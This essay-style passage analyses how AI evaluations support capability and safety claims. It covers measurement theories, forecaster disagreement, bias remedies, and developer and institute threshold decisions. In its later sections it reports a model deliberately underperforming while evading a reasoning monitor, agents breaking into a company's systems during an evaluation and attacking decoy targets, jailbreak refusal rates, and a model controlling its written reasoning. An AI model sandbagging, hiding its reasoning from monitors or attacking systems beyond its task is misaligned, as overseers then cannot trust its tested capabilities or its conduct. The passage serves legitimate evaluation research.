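Even evaluators with no stake in the outcome have to assume something about what a score means. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) analysed the results of seven open language models on eight tasks under four theories from educational testing.

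The simplest theory treats capability as average accuracy. Another, item response theory, also takes account of how hard the questions are. In its simplest form, the probability that a model with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(θ − b)])

A model that gets 80% of questions right must have an ability about 1.4 above their difficulty. If easy questions have difficulty −1 and hard ones have difficulty 1, a score of 80% means an ability of 0.4 on the easy questions and 2.4 on the hard ones. Jo and Wilson found that one model was equally accurate on a word task and at detecting sarcasm, but its estimated ability was lower for sarcasm because those questions were easier. Two evaluators could therefore disagree about whether the model does equally well in both domains because one compares accuracy and the other compares ability.

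The other two theories estimate separate skills, and the choice between them changed the explanation of a failure. Several models were bad at recommending films. In one analysis, social reasoning was the only skill that could account for this, so the models received low marks for it. The other analysis also included knowledge of the world as a skill, attributed the failure to that, and gave the same models markedly higher marks for social reasoning. Both analyses used the same model answers, but they would lead an evaluator to different conclusions about whether social reasoning carries over from sarcasm to films.

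Average accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, so someone who only wants to choose the best model may not need to worry about the theory. Jo and Wilson recommend an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators state what a higher score should mean, which skills they think the tasks require, and which conditions they held fixed. They also ask evaluators to repeat the analysis under another plausible theory when possible.

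### Disagreement among forecasters

Discussing evidence doesn't always resolve evaluators' disagreements, which suggests that they don't disagree only because they have seen different evidence. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports a study in which the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI discuss the evidence with 11 who were sceptical of the danger. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The two sides hardly converged, and by the end the median worried participant still gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the median sceptic gave 0.12%.

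The participants also looked for questions about the next few years whose answers would change their minds. Even the best of these was expected to close only a small part of the gap between the two sides. Both sides may still have read the evidence fairly, because a forecast about 2100 also depends on beliefs about politics, human error and much else. It should be easier to agree on whether a skill transfers from mathematics to debugging, since an experiment can settle that within months.

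In 2026 the institute wrote, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, that recent results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. This is a reason for anyone with similar expectations to raise their forecasts of benchmark scores. It is much weaker evidence about practical work, where gains have often been smaller than the scores would suggest. The finding also doesn't show whether the experts were wrong because of bias, old information or the difficulty of predicting rapid growth.

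Nobody seems to have repeated Koehler's experiment with people who evaluate AI. The nearest evidence is a 2024 experiment by Kloft and colleagues, cited by Altmeyer and colleagues, in which people performed a task better when they wrongly believed that an AI system was helping them, even if the experimenters had described the system negatively. This shows that expectations about AI can affect human performance, but it doesn't show whether they affect how evaluators judge a report.

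Researchers could test directly, and fairly cheaply, whether AI evaluators rate a study's methods more highly when they welcome its result. They could recruit optimists and sceptics about transfer and give each of them the same description of a debugging experiment, with either a positive or a negative result. If a welcome result raised each side's rating of the methods by half a standard deviation, about 130 evaluators would be enough to detect the pattern with 80% probability. Until someone runs this test, the evidence that AI evaluators have this bias comes from studies of other people. The bias is very plausible, but nobody knows how large it is or whether it is stronger among optimists or sceptics.

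### Remedies

Altmeyer and colleagues recommend that researchers be mindful of human bias and discuss it openly in their papers, but good intentions may not be enough. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death penalty experiment and asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, which did little to reduce their bias. It helped much more to ask participants whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. AI evaluators can ask themselves similar questions without any extra testing, such as whether they would have trusted the scoring program if the score had fallen.

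Stating a prior helps readers separate an evaluator's opinion of a claim from their opinion of the experiment that tests it. If a sceptic writes "5% before, 22% after", a reader can work out the Bayes factor and apply it to their own prior. But people may not state their priors honestly. Borjas and Breznau suspect that some researchers in the immigration experiment hid unpopular views because the organisers could see their answers. An evaluator who works for a developer, or for a group that campaigns against one, has a similar reason to sound more open-minded than they are.

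Fixing the criteria beforehand makes the judgement depend less on the evaluator's honesty. Because Zhu had a written plan, a prediction about the general factor that missed by 0.1 points counted as a failure. Without the plan, it would have been easy to call it a success. The plan should also cover the choices that gave the immigration teams so much freedom. In a transfer experiment, these include the prompts, the baseline, the number of attempts and the scoring program. If the harness breaks and the evaluator has to depart from the plan, they should report the results both under the original plan and with the change. A plan cannot, however, prevent someone from choosing a test that the favoured claim is almost certain to pass.

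Blinding addresses a different part of the problem. Reviewers can judge an experiment's design before they know its result, as researchers did in the immigration experiment, where they rated one another's plans from written descriptions. Graders can also mark answers without knowing whether the trained model or the control wrote them. This is hard with language models, since a mathematics-trained model may be recognizable from its habit of putting its answer in a box or writing "Wait" every few lines. Software could rewrite all the answers in one style, but it might also correct errors in some of them.

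In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together, so they can agree on which test to use. In the dispute about analogies, each side ran its own experiments instead, and then they argued about whether a model that uses code to count letters is still reasoning by analogy. They could have settled that question before anyone saw a score.

Before a transfer experiment, a sceptic and an optimist could each write down how probable each outcome would be if transfer were real and if it were not. Suppose they agree that, without transfer, a clear lead over the control copy has a probability of 0.02. They will then have to update by the same factor if that lead appears. If the sceptic instead says 0.5, the optimist can ask what else would produce such a lead, and they can add a control for it before they spend money on training.

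## How developers, institutes and regulators decide in practice

Developers of the most capable models also set some of their criteria in advance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, describes dangerous abilities and defines two thresholds, High and Critical, at which the company requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI reports its findings in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish alongside new models.

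One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates how the standard of evidence depends on the claim. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical laboratory knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%, but it refused many questions. Its score rises to 90% if refusals count as correct. OpenAI uses the higher figure to assess the model's danger, because a refusal may hide knowledge that an attacker could extract. A laboratory deciding whether to buy the model would count the same refusals as failures.

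| Claim | Who supplies the evidence | What has been enough in practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The product is useful | The seller in principle, but often the customer | Benchmark scores, or the customer's own trial |
| The model is dangerous | Nobody has to prove it, because the developer takes precautions unless it can rule the danger out | Passing indirect tests, or a small gain over a model near the threshold |
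| The model is safe | The developer, which usually also judges the evidence | Failing indirect tests, or tests of the safeguards |

United States law requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims about their products before they make them. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission applied this rule to what was in effect a transfer claim. Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission alleged that the underlying model worked well only on academic writing and was right about 53% of the time on general text. Most product claims never get this scrutiny. For example, academic researchers rather than a regulator tested the claim that legal research tools were "hallucination-free".

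### ChatGPT agent and the argument from small steps

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated the model as having reached the threshold anyway.

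In tests, ChatGPT agent corrected errors in published laboratory procedures better than OpenAI's earlier models did, but worse than the median expert. It was no better than the earlier models at virology troubleshooting. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought that it could speed up the work of people with laboratory experience, but that its mistakes could still set semi-experienced users back by months.

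None of these tests involved a novice working in a laboratory, so OpenAI had to judge from the model's answers how much it would help one in practice. It argued that its previous models were already close to the threshold, and that several improvements could together push a model over it even if each looked minor. This is a good reason not to wait for a large jump, because a developer who compares each model only with its predecessor might never see such a jump. The argument doesn't show that ChatGPT agent had crossed the threshold, but a precaution doesn't require proof when missing a real danger would be much worse than a false alarm.

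The laboratory trial with novices from the same summer couldn't rule out substantial help, so it doesn't show that the decision was a mistake either. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying the model as High without definitive evidence.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and three separate skills

OpenAI gave a more explicit argument when it treated a coding model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, in February 2026. High here means that a model removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. As OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains, the company studied past incidents that caused severe harm, concluded that each had required three skills,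 and chose a test for each skill:

| Skill | Test | Result (GPT-5.2-Codex in brackets) | What the test leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding and exploiting serious flaws | Professional-level hacking puzzles | About the same as GPT-5.2-Codex | Anything beyond isolated skills and pre-scripted attacks |
| Consistency | Finding and exploiting real flaws in web applications, scored on single attempts | 90% (87%) | Flaws in operating systems and other software |
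| Carrying out a whole attack | 15 simulated networks | 12 passed (8) | Hardened targets and the clutter of a real network |

OpenAI says a model must excel on all three tests to have High capability, but that excelling on them is not sufficient to establish it. Failing any test would therefore count strongly against High, while passing all three only makes High more likely. Suppose every High model would pass all three, and so would half of the models below High. An evaluator who initially thought there was a 20% chance that a model was High should raise that to 33% after it passes. That is enough to justify a precaution, but not to announce that the model can automate cyberattacks. OpenAI said only that it could not rule this out.

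The three passes also don't show that the model can combine the three skills in one attack. Reynolds described the same problem with legal tools. A simulated network counted as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would pass 56% of the time. The web test measures consistency, but on flaws that OpenAI's experts consider relatively straightforward. A model could be reliable on simple flaws and only occasionally complete a long attack.

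A test by Irregular, a security laboratory, came closer to testing the combination. Its CyScenarioBench requires a model to plan and carry out multi-stage attacks, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the scenarios. This is evidence against High capability. OpenAI reported the result but kept the High classification, which is reasonable for a precaution.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, used the same formula for Astra at the higher threshold. Astra did so well in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out Critical capability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) went further, stating that Astra meets the Critical threshold.

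A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. So OpenAI built a second version from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

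OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts found that the copy of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the public version's defences, and asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system succeeded within 12 hours.

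This evidence is much more direct than that for ChatGPT agent, because Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in real, well-defended software. Concluding that it could do the same to "many" critical systems still requires extrapolating from these targets. OpenAI's list of catastrophic scenarios includes attacks on industrial control systems and international finance, which may differ greatly from a browser. People also intervened slightly, by noticing the missing defences and setting a new goal.

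The results from Irregular support part of the claim. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded at least once in nine of ten CyScenarioBench scenarios. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened". The disagreement matters little for the decision to add safeguards, but it would affect estimates of which systems Astra could break into.

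### Deciding that a danger is absent

The same system card puts Astra below the Critical threshold in biology, which concerns helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or completing the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI used four prediction tasks with less dangerous biology as substitutes. The scores are the better of Astra's and, where OpenAI reports one, those of a version trained not to refuse:

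| What the model had to predict | Score | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which altered virus shells would package successfully | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| How mutations would change the function of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses could enter which mammals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations would appear as a virus and its host evolved (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Low scores are reassuring only to the extent that the dangerous work requires these predictions. An expert who can't predict which variant will work might make several variants and test them. OpenAI acknowledges that the thresholds were hard to set, and for the last three tasks it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

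OpenAI also describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model can do, and results elsewhere in the card make that caveat more serious. When testers told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to do this covertly. This makes a model's failure on a test weaker evidence that it is safe, though it doesn't suggest that Astra held back in the biology tests.

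Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In July 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities too, and gave it the same protections as Opus 5.

The decision on Claude Mythos 5 in June was closer. Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Both statements can be true because a model reaches CB-2 only if it lets a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise that a new weapon requires, and a model can be very helpful without replacing an expert. If the threshold had been "significant help", the same evidence would have put Mythos 5 above it.

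When Anthropic also placed the later Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, MCNAIR independently reviewed the public evidence and noted that the finding depends heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. Such evaluations can come closer to real weapons research than a quiz does, but they are slow to repeat for each new model, and outsiders can hardly repeat them.

Developers sometimes avoid the question by comparing models. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below its threshold for automating AI research because the model did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This is a predictive transfer claim, since it assumes that a model with lower scores on all the tests is also worse at research the tests don't cover. The high correlations between benchmarks make that plausible for two models from one developer, unless the weaker one was specially trained in something the tests miss.

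### Deciding that safeguards are enough

Once a developer treats a model as dangerous, it can no longer argue that the model is safe because the model lacks dangerous capabilities. The developer has to show that its safeguards work, including against attacks nobody has tried yet. This is also a transfer claim, because it assumes that results from tested attacks hold for untested ones.

OpenAI tested this claim fairly well. Half the jailbreaks in its tests (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. On the cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one past Astra's refusals, so OpenAI adds other safeguards, such as software that monitors conversations.

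OpenAI also has to show that the model won't attack anyone on its own initiative. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then built a test with decoy targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to add that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. That caveat is right, particularly because the test resembles a single known incident.

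OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership decides, so OpenAI both bears the burden of proof and judges whether it has met it. The group and the leadership rely on an internal report, and the public sees a summary of it.

### Where the skill came from

Neither cybersecurity assessment in OpenAI's two 2026 cards establishes whether the model's skill came from general improvement or from training on cyber tasks. The GPT-5.3-Codex card links the model's success to a better ability to make steady progress on long tasks, which would be a general improvement. This is only a plausible explanation, because OpenAI describes no experiment that compares versions with and without cyber training.

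Claude Opus 5, however, may be a case in which strong general skills did not fully carry over to dangerous ones. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model matches or beats Mythos 5 on some evaluations but is weaker at cyberattacks and biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. This is a commentator's interpretation, and the comparison is not controlled because the two models differ in other ways.

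The source of Astra's cyber skill affects what developers can expect from later models, but not whether Astra itself needs safeguards. If the skill comes mainly from targeted training, developers can limit it by leaving that training out. But if it comes with general programming skill, every better coding model will need the same safeguards.

### The UK institute's narrower conclusions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has been stricter about what its results imply. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models that anyone can download with those that companies keep private. It found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity. AISI limited this estimate to cybersecurity, writing that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn".

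AISI's own data suggest why caution is sensible, because its two kinds of cyber test gave different results for the same model. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.5. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus. Results on the short tasks were a poor guide to the long attack, even though both belong to the same domain. AISI says it can't tell whether models got stuck because they lacked cyber skills or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. Its networks also had no active defenders.

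AISI's sentence is too strong if taken literally. Scores in different domains correlate, so a model's cyber results carry some information about its other abilities. But those correlations come mostly from comparing many models at once, and the gap between two groups of models could easily differ from domain to domain. AISI is a public body whose figures other people will quote, and it can test biology directly, so it loses little by declining to guess.

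AISI showed the same restraint with Astra. It found that the model could control the content of its written reasoning, following the testers' constraint in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This ability could help a model hide its intentions from a monitor. AISI hadn't directly tested whether Astra evades monitors, so it made no claim about how well monitoring works overall.

### Why a result should imply safety

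In the essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman criticises developers for publishing strong results on tests of dangerous abilities and then calling the models safe without explaining how the results support that conclusion. If a model beats experts on a biology test and its developer still considers it below the danger threshold, readers need to know what the test leaves out and what score would have changed the developer's mind.

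The 2026 cards address part of this criticism. OpenAI lists the limitations of each cyber test for GPT-5.3-Codex and gives a threshold for every biology test it used on Astra. The thresholds still need justification. Astra scored 0.45 where OpenAI had set the limit at 0.75, but the card does not explain why a model scoring 0.74 would be safe.

Salaudeen and colleagues propose a procedure that would make such gaps easier to find. It asks what exactly someone is claiming, what they actually tested, and whether the two match. To answer the third question, an evaluator considers five types of validity, which we can apply to the claim that GPT-5.3-Codex is High in cybersecurity:

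| Type of validity | Question | Evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Do the tests cover the whole ability? | Partly. They leave out phishing and opponents who adapt |
| Criterion | Do the scores agree with another accepted measure? | Not clearly. It solved none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios |
| Construct | Do the scores reflect the ability and not something else? | Mostly. The model found secrets in a logging service that the designers had exposed by mistake, and OpenAI patched this |
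| External | Would the result hold in other settings? | Uncertain. Real networks have more distractions and better defences |
| Consequential | What happens if people use the scores this way? | The classification brings safeguards, which can also hinder people who defend networks |

The evidence in the table is weak support for "this model is High" but adequate support for "we can't rule it out", which is the claim OpenAI made. Filling in the rows takes judgement. For example, the logging-service shortcut counts against construct validity if the test was meant to measure code-breaking, but a real attacker would use such a shortcut.

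Many benchmarks supply little of the evidence this procedure needs. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) audited 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% reported uncertainty or used statistical tests. A benchmark can be valid without evidence of construct validity, but its users then have to take that on trust. The audit covered published benchmarks, so it doesn't measure the quality of developers' private tests.

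Missing error margins can affect a safety classification. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex too inconsistent to be classed as High. On its main consistency test, that model scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. Each model attempted 34 web applications three times. Even if all 102 attempts were independent, the 3-point difference would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. If the classifications were based on this test, the two models ended up in different classes because of a gap that chance could easily produce.

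### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, but it doesn't specify when a test result justifies a conclusion about another setting. Developers who sign the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act also commit to evaluations with external validity, which roughly means that the results should be a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. They also commit to putting as much effort into eliciting the model's capabilities as a realistic attacker would.

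California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, even if the developer drew the wrong conclusion from its tests. The law does not specify how closely a test must resemble the danger it is meant to assess.
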